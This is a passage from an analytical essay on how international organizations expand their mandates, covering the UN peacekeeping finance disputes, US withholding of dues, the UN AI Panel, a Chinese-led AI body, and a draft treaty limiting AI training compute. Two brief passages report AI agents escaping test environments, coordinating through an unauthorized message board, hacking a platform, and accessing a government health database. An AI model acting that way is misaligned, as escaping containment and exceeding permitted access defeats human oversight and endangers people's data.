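The test is also looser than the one in *Reparation for Injuries*, because the Court asked only whether an action was "appropriate" to the UN's purposes, not whether a power was "essential" to its duties. Gadkowski cites the legal scholar Nigel White, who observed that the Court relied less on any need for the Assembly's power than on the lack of a rule against it. Judge Moreno Quintana, one of the dissenters, argued against invoking implied powers where the Charter expressly provides for the situation. On that view, the Article 43 procedure left no room for improvised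 forces, even though states had never used it.

The presumption has limits, as the WHO's failed request on nuclear weapons later showed. A specialized agency has a narrower field than the UN, so a state can more easily show that the agency has acted outside it.

The opinion also left open what members were obliged to pay. The Assembly had said that it needed guidance on this, but the Court ruled only on whether the costs were UN expenses. Judge Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, who was in the majority, complained in his *Separate Opinion* that this made the guidance less useful than it should have been.

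### The Article 19 crisis

The Assembly accepted the Court's opinion in December 1962, but the states refusing to pay did not change their position. Under Article 19 of the Charter, a member whose arrears reach two full years' contributions "shall have no vote" in the Assembly, although the Assembly can let it vote if it could not pay for reasons beyond its control. By 1964 the Soviet Union had passed this limit, and France was close to it.

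The United States decided to press for the penalty. According to the US State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States 1964–1968, Volume XXXIII*, American officials knew this might paralyse the UN, but they feared that ignoring the shortfall would also endanger it. Talks with Moscow failed. To avoid a confrontation, the UN General Assembly held its 1964 session almost entirely by consensus, which severely limited what it could do. The Assembly's records show that when Albania tried to restore normal voting in February 1965, the president replied that the earlier "no-vote decision" bound him.

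Canada and Britain then backed away from the American position, and Adlai Stevenson, the US ambassador to the UN, warned that inflexibility could destroy the organization. The White House considered a compromise. In *Memorandum From the President’s Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, McGeorge Bundy suggested that the Soviet Union might make an adequate contribution in return for a promise that the UN would not charge it for future operations to which it fundamentally objected.

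The members settled the matter without that bargain. The UN General Assembly's *1331st Plenary Meeting* (1965) records the consensus of 1 September that the Assembly would resume its normal work, that nobody would raise Article 19 over the two forces, and that voluntary contributions, including substantial ones from highly developed countries, would cover the shortfall. Albania said it would not contribute even on those terms.

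The American government had already decided to claim the same exemption in return. Secretary of State Dean Rusk advised in *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rusk to President Johnson* that the Assembly would no longer support the American position, although the Court and an overwhelming majority of members once had. If the major powers did not have to pay for large activities they opposed, the United States would consider that rule "applicable to the US". Rusk thought the rule would also protect the United States from being outvoted by African and Asian members. He preferred to avoid a vote on the question, partly because he doubted that the Assembly would formally admit it had weakened its own power to tax.

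In *Memorandum of Conversation*, Thomas Judd of the State Department recorded that Rusk told the British ambassador the United States should be able to refuse money not only for peacekeeping but also for, say, a costly UN trade and development programme. On 16 August 1965 Arthur Goldberg, Stevenson's successor, made the position public by telling a UN committee that if any member could make exceptions to collective financial responsibility, the United States reserved the same option where it had strong and compelling reasons.

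France and the Soviet Union thus won the dispute despite losing the legal argument, because the other members were unwilling to break up the Assembly over the debt. Their refusal helped to change who controlled peacekeeping. The Security Council has authorized almost every later force, so a permanent member can now veto an operation before being billed for it. The refusing states obtained in practice much of what the Court had denied them on the question of which organ may send troops.

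### American withholding since 2011

The United States also withheld money from UNESCO, but that dispute was over membership, not a new task. American laws from the 1990s forbid payments to UN agencies that admit Palestine as a full member. UNESCO admitted it in October 2011 by 107 votes to 14, and the United States stopped paying its dues, which made up 22 percent of the agency's budget. The United States lost its vote in UNESCO's General Conference two years later, left the agency at the end of 2018 owing more than $600 million, and rejoined in 2023. UNESCO cut programmes and staff but did not reverse its decision on Palestine. The United States has since announced that it will withdraw again at the end of December 2026.

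The withholding that began in 2025 is much broader. *The Trump Administration Signals Major Reevaluation of U.S. Engagement with International Organizations* (Cogan, 2025) found that the account that pays many American dues had made no payments since the change of administration that January. The United States is responsible for 22 percent of the UN's regular budget and pays 25 percent of the peacekeeping budget. By May 2025 it owed about $1.5 billion to each. In early 2026, UN officials put its debt to the regular budget alone at more than $2 billion.

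Congress had already approved much of this money, so the administration asked it to cancel the spending. In July 2025 Congress agreed to a package of cuts that included more than $200 million in dues to international organizations and $360 million for peacekeeping. The White House budget office argued that the cuts would encourage organizations to "down-scope their sprawling missions". A second request, to cancel about $500 million more in dues and nearly $400 million for peacekeeping, was still pending when the funds expired on 30 September.

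For 2026 the administration requested no money for the UN's regular or peacekeeping budgets. It also proposed to stop paying dues to the WHO, the ILO and UNESCO, but to keep funding the IAEA, the OPCW and ICAO, which it considered useful to American security. In January 2026 it announced that the United States would leave 66 international bodies, about half of them in the UN system.

The effects were quick. In March 2025 the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, began a review of how the UN carries out all its mandates. He later set a target of cutting the secretariat by a fifth, and the UN proposed cutting its 2026 budget by more than $500 million. The official leading the review denied that it was a cost-cutting exercise, but accepted that the UN had to look at its resources. At the WHO, which the United States left with about $260 million in dues unpaid, members approved a budget of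 $4.2 billion for 2026–27, about a fifth less than the organization had first proposed.

It is less clear that the money will return if these organizations narrow their work. *When the host turns hostile* argues that earlier American withdrawals and funding cuts were responses to particular alleged flaws, such as bias against Israel, whereas current policy treats entire categories of international cooperation as contrary to American interests. An organization can drop a programme to satisfy a specific complaint, but it has much less to offer a government that objects to its whole field.

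### Money that widens a mandate

Refusing to pay restrains an organization, but voluntary contributions can expand its work. Völkerrechtsblog notes that these can come from foundations, companies and individuals as well as from members. Donors often earmark this money, so the organization may spend it only on a purpose they choose. A donor can therefore build up a field of work without persuading most members to pay for it, and the governing body has little reason to turn down a programme that costs the other members nothing.

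The UN's development work grew through voluntary funding. By 1962 the regular budget covered a modest amount of technical assistance, while two separate funds ran on voluntary contributions. After the attacks of September 2001, the IAEA used a voluntary fund to expand its work helping states protect nuclear material from terrorists, a task its statute does not list. Many governments valued this work, and voluntary funding spared the others from paying for it. But a programme with staff and several years of results is hard to close, and members may later have to choose between ending it and funding it through their dues.

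At the WHO, assessed contributions made up only about 16 percent of the 2020–21 budget, so donors' preferences had a large influence on its work. Polio eradication, for example, accounted for about a fifth of the 2018–19 budget. The members had adopted the goal of eradication in 1988, so it was clearly within the WHO's mandate, but donors strongly influenced how large the program was relative to other work.

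In 2022 the members agreed to raise assessed contributions in stages to half of the WHO's 2022–23 base budget by 2030–31. They approved increases of 20 percent in 2023 and again in 2025. This should make the WHO less dependent on a few donors and give the full membership more control over its priorities. It also means that a state outvoted on a new programme will have to help pay for it, whereas it could have declined to contribute to one funded voluntarily.

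### Who can use this safeguard

Withholding money works much faster than a legal challenge. The UN began its review within two months of the change of government in Washington, whereas an advisory opinion can take years. The best argument for withholding is that a state can do it even when it has no court to go to. Where each organ judges its own powers and the law presumes that its judgment is right, a member that sincerely believes an operation is unlawful may have no other way to avoid supporting it. The objection is that the member then judges its own case, and nothing stops it from calling a merely unwelcome programme unlawful.

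Small payers cannot use withholding as leverage, because the poorest UN members pay only 0.001 percent of the regular budget and the organization would lose almost nothing if one of them stopped. They also risk losing their General Assembly vote under Article 19, a penalty the Soviet Union escaped. In February 2026, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, Ghana, Togo, and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had each paid enough to bring their arrears below the Article 19 limit. Cogan notes that the United States could in time lose its vote too, but the members would then have to decide whether to enforce the rule against the state whose money they most need. Small states can try to block a budget by voting together, though Russia's allies failed to do this over the OPCW's power to attribute chemical attacks.

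Withholding assessed contributions is also imprecise, because dues pay for work the objector supports as well as work it opposes. Refusing to give earmarked money is more precise and breaks no treaty, but it affects only programmes that depend on that money. Neither method does much to limit powers that cost little to use. For example, the United States objects to the WHO's influence in health emergencies, but even if the WHO had to cut its vaccination programmes, its director-general could still declare an emergency after a few meetings of experts.

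## The first international AI bodies and the objections to them

The UN gave its scientific panel on artificial intelligence no new money, so a government that dislikes the panel has little funding to withhold. The United States objected to the panel as a step towards global control of AI. China has since founded a separate organization in Shanghai, with its own treaty, members and dues. In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to warn each other about serious AI incidents, without creating a new body. None of these arrangements includes the inspection powers found in some proposed AI treaties.

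### What the Panel may do

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI on 26 August 2025 by adopting resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). No state had to ratify the resolution, and the Assembly can change it by passing another. The Panel has 40 experts, who serve "in their personal capacity" for three years. The secretary-general recommends candidates after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two experts may share a nationality or affiliation, and none may work for the UN.

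The resolution defines the Panel's task narrowly. The experts issue "evidence-based scientific assessments synthesizing and analysing existing research" on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. They write one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year, which can include thematic briefs on subjects they choose. The preamble limits the Panel's activities to "the non-military domain". The Panel can summarize research on whether chatbots help hackers, but it cannot tell governments to license chatbots, and it cannot assess the use of AI in missile guidance. The wording became more precise during the negotiations. The draft that the United Nations (2025) circulated in February said only that the Panel would "regularly produce assessments", without specifying how many.

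The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting of governments and other groups that lasts up to two days. Its co-chairs write a summary.

Governments also tried to keep UN staff from steering the Panel. Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments wanted to confine the UN to administrative and logistical support because its agencies compete for mandates and donors' money. They declined to make the UN's digital technology office the Panel's secretariat and relied on a group of agencies instead. This makes it harder for UN officials to repeat what UNESCO officials did in bioethics.

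But the limits on the Panel have weak points. Governments could not agree on detailed working rules, so the resolution does not specify who writes them. At the UN's climate science panel, governments help define the questions and approve the summaries for policymakers. Oweke reports that developing countries wanted a looser version of that arrangement for the AI Panel and that richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. The result protects the science, but it also leaves the experts to decide for themselves when a sentence becomes "prescriptive".

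The Panel and the Dialogue also have no automatic end date. The Assembly "may" decide whether they continue when it reviews its wider digital agreement, in the session that begins in September 2027. The Panel members' terms are a firmer limit, because they expire on 11 February 2029 and the Panel will then need new appointments.

### The vote of February 2026

The Assembly adopted the AI resolution, 79/325, without a vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United States demanded a vote at the same meeting on a resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against it. It did not demand a vote on the AI resolution.

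The United States objected later. On 12 February 2026 it requested a recorded vote on the appointment of the 40 experts. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and more than 70 members did not vote. Ukraine said it supported the Panel but had serious reservations about the expert Russia had nominated.

The American delegate called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations. She urged the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will shape economic and strategic competition. The Philippine newspaper Inquirer also quotes her saying the United States would "not cede authority over AI" to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence. She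 complained that the UN had chosen the experts in a "nontransparent way".

Uruguay replied for the Group of 77 and China, the developing countries' bloc. It regretted the vote and repeated the bloc's call for "comprehensive international frameworks" that give poorer countries a fair part in governing AI. Mexico praised the care taken over the selection. Britain asked the experts to agree on and publish rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling disagreement. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own AI skills and computing) as a "core issue". In the UN's summary of the debate, no delegate directly answered the charge of overreach.

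The complaint about selection has some merit, because the resolution required published criteria for candidates but did not require the secretary-general to explain why he chose one qualified person over another. Guterres said that the 40 members came from more than 2,600 candidates after a review by three UN bodies, including UNESCO.

### Comparing the objection with the text

The claim of overreach is hard to defend legally because the UN, unlike the WHO, has general powers. The Charter requires the Assembly to initiate studies that promote economic and social cooperation, and a yearly summary of research easily qualifies. The resolution also gives neither the Panel nor the Dialogue power to regulate states or companies.

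The objection is stronger as a prediction. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, due in New York in 2027, must consult governments to agree on "common understandings on priority areas for international artificial intelligence governance". These will feed into the review at which the Assembly may decide the Panel's future. Some supporters openly want more than research summaries. Spain, which helped to lead the negotiations, said after the vote that AI requires "governance frameworks that no State can build by itself". The Panel's findings could also influence governments without binding them, as the WHO's travel advice did in 2003. But the Assembly cannot impose binding AI rules on its members. Such rules would almost certainly require a treaty, which the United States could refuse to join.

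The United States objects to more than the Panel's scope. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the American position to the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025. In the plan, the administration complained that many international efforts favour "burdensome regulations" and are open to growing influence from the Chinese Communist Party. It would rather set standards in practice by getting other countries to adopt American technology. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. He repeated the point at a summit in New Delhi eight days after the vote on the Panel, according to SpaceDaily's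 *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). Given these objections, tighter drafting would probably not have won American support.

### The Panel's first months

The Panel first met on 3 March 2026, and the first full Dialogue took place in Geneva that July. In September the Panel published a thematic brief on AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) summarizes the Panel's account of a July incident in which agents built by OpenAI broke out of their test environments, coordinated through an unauthorized message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

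The brief came out as world leaders were gathering in New York. The clause on briefs was useful because an annual report would have been too slow. The clause also lets the Panel choose when to publish and on what subject, and Oweke notes that briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. Still, describing an incident is well within a mandate to assess risks.

On 23 September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. France, which convened it, argued that AI spreads knowledge useful for cyber, biological and chemical attacks, which would bring the technology within the Council's responsibilities. Resolution 79/325 does not prevent the Council from considering these risks, because its restriction to non-military matters applies only to the Panel and the Dialogue. France also relied on international peace and security, the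 first of the "core missions" that the United States had told the UN to return to. Kratsios warned the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### The Shanghai organization

Twenty-nine states, including China, Russia, Indonesia and Pakistan, signed the agreement establishing the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records that eight more, including Iran and Vietnam, signed two weeks later. The total has since reached 38. Guterres attended the launch and called the organization a "natural development" of an earlier Chinese initiative, according to KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*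 (2026).

Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law in Greece, has analysed the agreement article by article. Article 2 sets four purposes: making human-centred AI available to all, expanding cooperation in a fair environment, narrowing the gap between countries, and addressing AI's risks together. Article 3 limits the organization to civilian AI and gives it these functions:

- match members that need AI products or services with members that can supply them
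- help members build their AI capacity
- "align and coordinate" AI development strategies, governance rules and technical standards
- support joint research and open-source development
- promote global AI governance and its convergence with the UN's work
- cooperate with other international organizations.

The civilian limit excludes military AI but still covers hospitals, banks, schools and everywhere else people use AI. "Align and coordinate" is the most open-ended of the functions. It could mean publishing a comparison of national laws, but a more ambitious Council could use it to justify a model law, a certification scheme or regular reviews of whether members' rules match.

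Magliveras suggests that the organization might produce legally binding principles without a new treaty. None of the functions he lists grants that power, and it would be difficult to show that coordination is impossible without it. A lawyer could more easily argue for the power from the organization's purpose of addressing risks "collectively". The organization may not need binding rules, because voluntary standards can gain force the way Codex standards did, or when public buyers adopt them.

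The Council, on which all members sit, may also create subsidiary bodies as necessary. This clause is normal and practical, but it means that a standards committee could start work without an amendment, as UNESCO's bioethics committee did.

### Votes, money and exit

A quorum of the Council is two-thirds of its members. The Council decides by consensus, but if every effort to reach consensus fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide. Magliveras calculates that 13 votes would be enough in an organization of 29 members. The correct figure is 14, because the quorum would be 20 and two-thirds of 20 is a little over 13. If all 38 signatories were members, the quorum would be 26 and the required vote 18. In both cases, slightly less than half of the membership could pass a decision against the objections of the other members present, and abstentions would lower the number further.

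The agreement takes effect after only three ratifications. Magliveras warns that a single vote could then decide a question, though this can happen only if one of the two members needed for a quorum abstains, since otherwise both must vote in favour. His broader concern is sound, because a few early members could adopt the rules of procedure and the financial regulations before most signatories have joined.

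The agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization may soon take effect. Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported on 9 November that China had become the first state to ratify it. Russia's prime minister signed a decree accepting the agreement later that month, according to Вести.ru's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*. The Russian business site Клерк.ру's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* says the agreement takes effect on 26 November 2026, but it gives the same date for the Russian decree, so it may have confused the two events.

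Members will pay annual dues on a scale based on that of the Universal Postal Union, a UN agency. The organization can also earn revenue from joint projects, which would make it less dependent on dues. It can accept money from other governments, companies and individuals, but the Council must approve these contributions, and they may not distort or alter the organization's purposes. These conditions would stop a donor from paying the organization to take on a new purpose. They would do less to stop a donor from funding a large standards programme while the other functions stayed small, much as donors did with polio at the WHO.

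A member can leave by giving at least a year's notice, but it still has to pay what it owes. The right to leave is the agreement's clearest protection for a state that loses a vote.

Outside experts disagree about how much the organization will shape norms. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), from a research institute in Slovakia, Michael Caster of the human rights group ARTICLE 19 argues that training officials and setting technical standards gradually shape what governments accept as best practice. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS doubts that norm-setting is the right place to start. She sees the organization mostly as a way to bring together work that China already does with individual countries. Xi Jinping's first offers, which include training and a weather warning system, support her reading. The two views are compatible, since officials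 may well adopt the rules they learn in training along with the software.

### A channel without an organization

The United States and China chose a much looser arrangement with each other. Their officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). After Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on AI to be held in November, ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

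The White House did not say when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). In November Treasury Secretary Bessent said either side would be able to warn the other promptly about a serious incident. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) also quotes him as expecting the two countries to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, the talks had not yet taken place and nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel.

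Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room* that for the channel to work, each government would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on a threshold for alerts, and both would probably need technical staff. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought the summit's limited results might already be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

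The channel has no constituent instrument, so it has no formal mandate to exceed, but it also has no written limits. The United States and China can widen it to cover model testing, or abandon it, without consulting anyone. Other countries have no part in it. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government health database. Nothing the United States and China have announced would entitle Australia to a warning of such an incident.

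### What a wary government can get from each

Governments that fear a wider scope will find the tightest wording in resolution 79/325. They cannot stop the Panel from existing by opting out, though, and the February vote showed that even the United States can be badly outnumbered in the Assembly. Their best opportunity is the review that begins in 2027, when they can press to keep the words "non-prescriptive" and "non-military" in any renewed terms and ask for published working rules.

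The Shanghai organization gives states a real choice about joining and leaving, but its functions are broad and members can be outvoted. An unsure signatory can delay ratification until it has seen the Council's rules of procedure and first subsidiary bodies, but it will then have no vote on them.

The incident channel gives its two participants almost complete control over its scope, but they give up an independent body that could check whether an alert is accurate or notice when one side fails to send one. Most governments cannot make the same choice, because they have no frontier AI developers of their own and so have little information to trade.

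## A draft AI treaty and the powers of its technical body

The most detailed draft of an AI treaty would give the United States and China joint control over limits on AI training that bind every member. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, wrote the full text and a commentary on each article in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Superintelligence here means AI much smarter than humans at every mental task, and MIRI's *Summary* (2026) argues that building it with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. No government has taken up the draft, and when Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published it in conference proceedings in July 2026, they conceded that the political will did not exist. But the draft specifies who could change the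 rules, how fast and over whose objections, which most proposals leave vague.

### Two organs and three bands of training

The Executive Council, which at first has only the United States and China as members, sets policy, adopts the budget and appoints a Director-General. The Director-General heads the Coalition Technical Body, which coordinates the tracking of AI chips and monitoring of data centres, decides which research to restrict, and proposes changes to the technical rules.

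The main limits are compute thresholds. The agreement prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a government must give the technical body the training code and access to the data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must also both approve the run in writing. Smaller runs need no permission. A separate limit of 10^23 FLOP applies to further training of models that existed when the agreement took effect. The technical body can make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology.

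The prohibited level is a tenth of the threshold at which the EU's AI Act adds duties, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed the prohibited level by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. In *International Agreements on AI Safety*, Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) found treaty proposals with thresholds from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. One proposal would have governments review the figure at least once a year, while some researchers want a revision every couple of months.

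There is good reason to allow revisions to the threshold, because a fixed one would gradually allow more capable models as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP two years from now would produce a model that would take 9 × 10^24 FLOP today. The draft restricts research to slow this progress, but they expect some to continue.

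### The safeguards for Council members

The Council has two members, and either can veto a decision of the technical body. The Council acts by consensus, so both members must agree. It can recall the Director-General before the four-year term ends. Its members set the regular budget and are the only ones who pay for it.

The Director-General has one power to act before getting the Council's approval. If "inaction poses a security risk", the Director-General can immediately change the compute thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research. The change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it, which makes this a sunset clause, unlike the tacit renewal in the AI Act.

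The veto is the strongest of these safeguards, since one government can use it alone. Recalling the Director-General appears to need both governments' agreement, because the consensus rule covers all "proactive" Council decisions, so China could not remove a Director-General whom the United States wanted to keep. Either government could also refuse to agree a budget, but it would then lose the inspections it uses to check whether the other is cheating.

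### A worked example

Suppose the Director-General learns of a training method that needs only a tenth of the usual computation, and on day 0 lowers the prohibited level from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. The order binds every party at once. If India has joined the treaty, and an Indian university has American and Chinese approval for a run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, India must now stop that run even though it had no vote on the order.

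Defying the order could lead to an attack. Under Article II, unauthorized development that breaks the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". Article XII lets any party take "Protective Actions" against such development, including sabotage and military strikes, if these are necessary, proportionate and a last resort. By changing a training limit, the Director-General would therefore change what could count as grounds for an attack. The Council reviews each action afterwards, but it needs consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

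It is unclear whether China could cancel the order on day 5. Its general veto over the technical body suggests that it could, and according to the commentary, fast decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". But under the emergency clause, changes "remain in effect for thirty days", and the clause mentions the veto only for the period after that. A Director-General could argue that the emergency clause prevails because it is more specific.

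On day 30, the United States wants to keep the lowered limit and China does not. Without consensus, the order lapses, the limit returns to 10^24 FLOP, and the Indian university can ask to resume its training run.

Nothing in the text forbids the Director-General from issuing the same order again on day 31. If the veto takes effect immediately, China can cancel each new order. If it does not, repeated orders could keep the lower limit in force for thirty days at a time, and China could not recall the Director-General without American agreement. The WHO's temporary recommendations on polio lasted more than ten years through repeated renewals. Scher and colleagues probably meant the veto to prevent such repetition, but they did not write this into the text.

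The order would also create pressure to tighten another rule. The draft allows clusters of up to 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, outside monitored facilities, partly because a cluster that size would need about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. But it could reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. To restore the two-year margin, the Director-General would have to cut the limit to fewer than two chips, which the emergency power also allows. The rules would then cover small laboratories and some hobbyists, whom the draft was meant to leave alone.

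### Where the scope could widen

The draft defines "dangerous AI activities" as those that substantially increase the risk of someone creating a superintelligence. Articles IV to IX make the term concrete, but its scope "may be elaborated and modified" through the operation of the agreement and the work of the technical body. The scope matters because credible information about such activities is the ground for a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at 24 hours' notice. The modification clause also gives subsequent practice more force than usual, because the parties would have agreed in advance that practice could change the term.

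The text is least clear about the technical body's power to redefine restricted research. Article VIII covers research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, training spread across unmonitored sites, and advances in AI chips. Parties may not fund, teach or publish research that the technical body classes as prohibited, so a new definition could make a university course unlawful. Article III lists the articles under which the technical body may propose ordinary changes but omits Article VIII, as does the article on revisions. Yet the Director-General's emergency power expressly includes research, and Article VIII lets the technical body modify the definitions "in accordance with the process described in Article III".

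The omission is probably not deliberate and may be an editing error. The list in the revision article begins with "such as", so it is not closed. In the commentary, Scher and colleagues also describe changes to the research definitions as going through Article III. An earlier draft by the same institute, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, included Article VIII in both lists. Still, a wary government could plausibly argue that the omission is deliberate, so that research limits can change for thirty days in an emergency but otherwise only by amendment. The power at issue is one of the most intrusive in the agreement.

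The earlier draft restricted any research into AI paradigms beyond machine learning. The November text restricts only research that would materially advance progress towards superintelligence or undermine verification, and it expressly permits work on specific applications such as drug discovery. The authors want to be able to add other approaches to the restrictions, such as brain-inspired AI, if these seem likely to lead to superintelligence. They also mention research on consumer hardware that can train AI efficiently.

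The purpose of the agreement could also widen. Scher and colleagues would keep the restrictions until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, and they suggest conditions for lifting them, such as a long record of success in making AI systems safe. They add that leaders may want progress on unemployment or concentrations of power first. The restrictions could then stay in force because states disagree about unemployment, even though they joined the agreement to prevent human extinction.

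### States outside the Council

The earlier MIRI draft has a conference where every party has one vote, and a council of 15 states that decides by majority. The November draft drops the conference. It gives the United States and China more protection than the earlier draft did, and removes most of the protection other members had.

| | United States or China, November text | Any other party, November text | Any party, earlier draft |
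|---|---|---|---|
| Can it end an emergency change after 30 days? | Yes, by withholding approval | No | Only with enough votes on the council |
| Can it block an amendment alone? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can it block a challenge inspection alone? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it pay towards the regular budget? | Yes | No | Yes |

Under the earlier draft, the Director-General's order could have stayed in force after day 30 even if both China and the United States objected. The Council's quorum was ten members, so six votes could have been enough. Governments with a Council seat therefore have good reason to prefer the November text, and those without one to prefer the earlier draft.

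The later articles do little for states outside the Council. Under Article XIV, amendments take effect as soon as the Council reaches consensus. The Council must send its proposals to all parties with an explanation, and other states can recommend changes, but the Council does not have to adopt them. The distinction between a technical adjustment and an amendment makes no difference to India, which can block neither, but it matters to the United States and China because they can veto an adjustment, whereas an amendment requires their active approval.

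The Council must also hold a review conference every three years and invite every party, but the conference cannot change anything. Any party can complain about how others apply the agreement, including misuse of Protective Actions, and the Council decides the complaint. The draft provides no appeal to a court. Each party has some influence over definitions because it sends a representative to the division that classifies research.

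The agreement has no end date, but a party's remaining option is to withdraw, which it can do on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests. During those months it must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it remains subject to Protective Actions, and members would normally refuse to sell it AI chips. A state that left because the technical body had outgrown its mandate would lose much of its AI industry, so the right to leave would seldom restrain the Council.

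### Why the authors chose this design

Scher and colleagues argue that no agreement can work unless both leading AI powers join, and that decision-making should reflect this. A small Council also makes the rules quicker to change. They want the technical body to act fast because AI changes fast, and they want the vetoes to stop "overzealous actors" from imposing misguided restrictions. The consensus rule is also meant to prevent a government from weakening the limits under short-term pressure.

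Abecassis, a co-author, has since described the agreement as a defensive military coalition and compared it with past coalitions that former enemies formed against an urgent common threat. This description makes the Council's small size less surprising, because wartime allies do not usually put their strategy to a vote of every member.

The draft treaty makes withdrawal costly because one country's departure could start an AI race. The paper cites North Korea, which left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions. It predicts that other states will join once they understand the danger, and proposes access to chips as an incentive and sanctions if needed.

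If their estimate of the danger is right, most of this follows. A state that could opt out of a new limit could build the system the limit was meant to prevent, which would defeat the agreement for everyone. The argument is much weaker for a government that thinks the risk is small or distant. Such a government would be accepting rules that two rivals can rewrite without it, and the design offers little to change its mind.

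### An agreement that ends unless renewed

A government unsure about the danger might prefer a trial period. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes a similar compute limit and asks when it should end. He calls a test for raising the limit a "relaxation condition". None of the treaties he surveyed, including the main nuclear ones, specified conditions under which its purpose would be fulfilled and the whole treaty would end.

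Finke recommends an initial period of five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the agreement. These would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. One possible condition is that well-paid attackers fail to make a capable model produce harmful output. The parties would have to agree to the conditions. If they could not, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. A party could also withdraw at four months' notice in extraordinary circumstances.

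He gives the final decision to the parties because they will disagree about the risk, and an organization acting alone might set conditions that are too lax or too strict. He also argues that governments will want a plausible way out, since their views on AI may change quickly, and that a government without enough freedom is more likely to cheat. He ranks preserving sovereignty second among his criteria for a good condition, after accuracy about the real level of risk. He bases the four-month notice period on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so that members can respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. If no such country existed, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

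This design gives an ordinary member much more bargaining power than the MIRI text does. If the technical body had stretched its powers by year five, a dissatisfied government could refuse to continue unless the others accepted tighter limits on the body. But Finke suggests that if unanimity looks too hard, a chosen group of signatories could decide for everyone, and states outside that group would then lose this protection. He also accepts that a fixed end date has drawbacks, since companies could spend the last year preparing to race ahead and lobbyists would know exactly when to apply pressure.

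Finke's proposed organization could also extend its own life by finding that the conditions for relaxing the limits had not been met. It would be the judge of those conditions, and it would become less important once it found that they had been met. Finke warns that some people may work to keep the limits in place after AI has become safe. The organization's own staff could be among them, even if they acted out of honest caution.

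### An "IAEA for AI" that grows by stages

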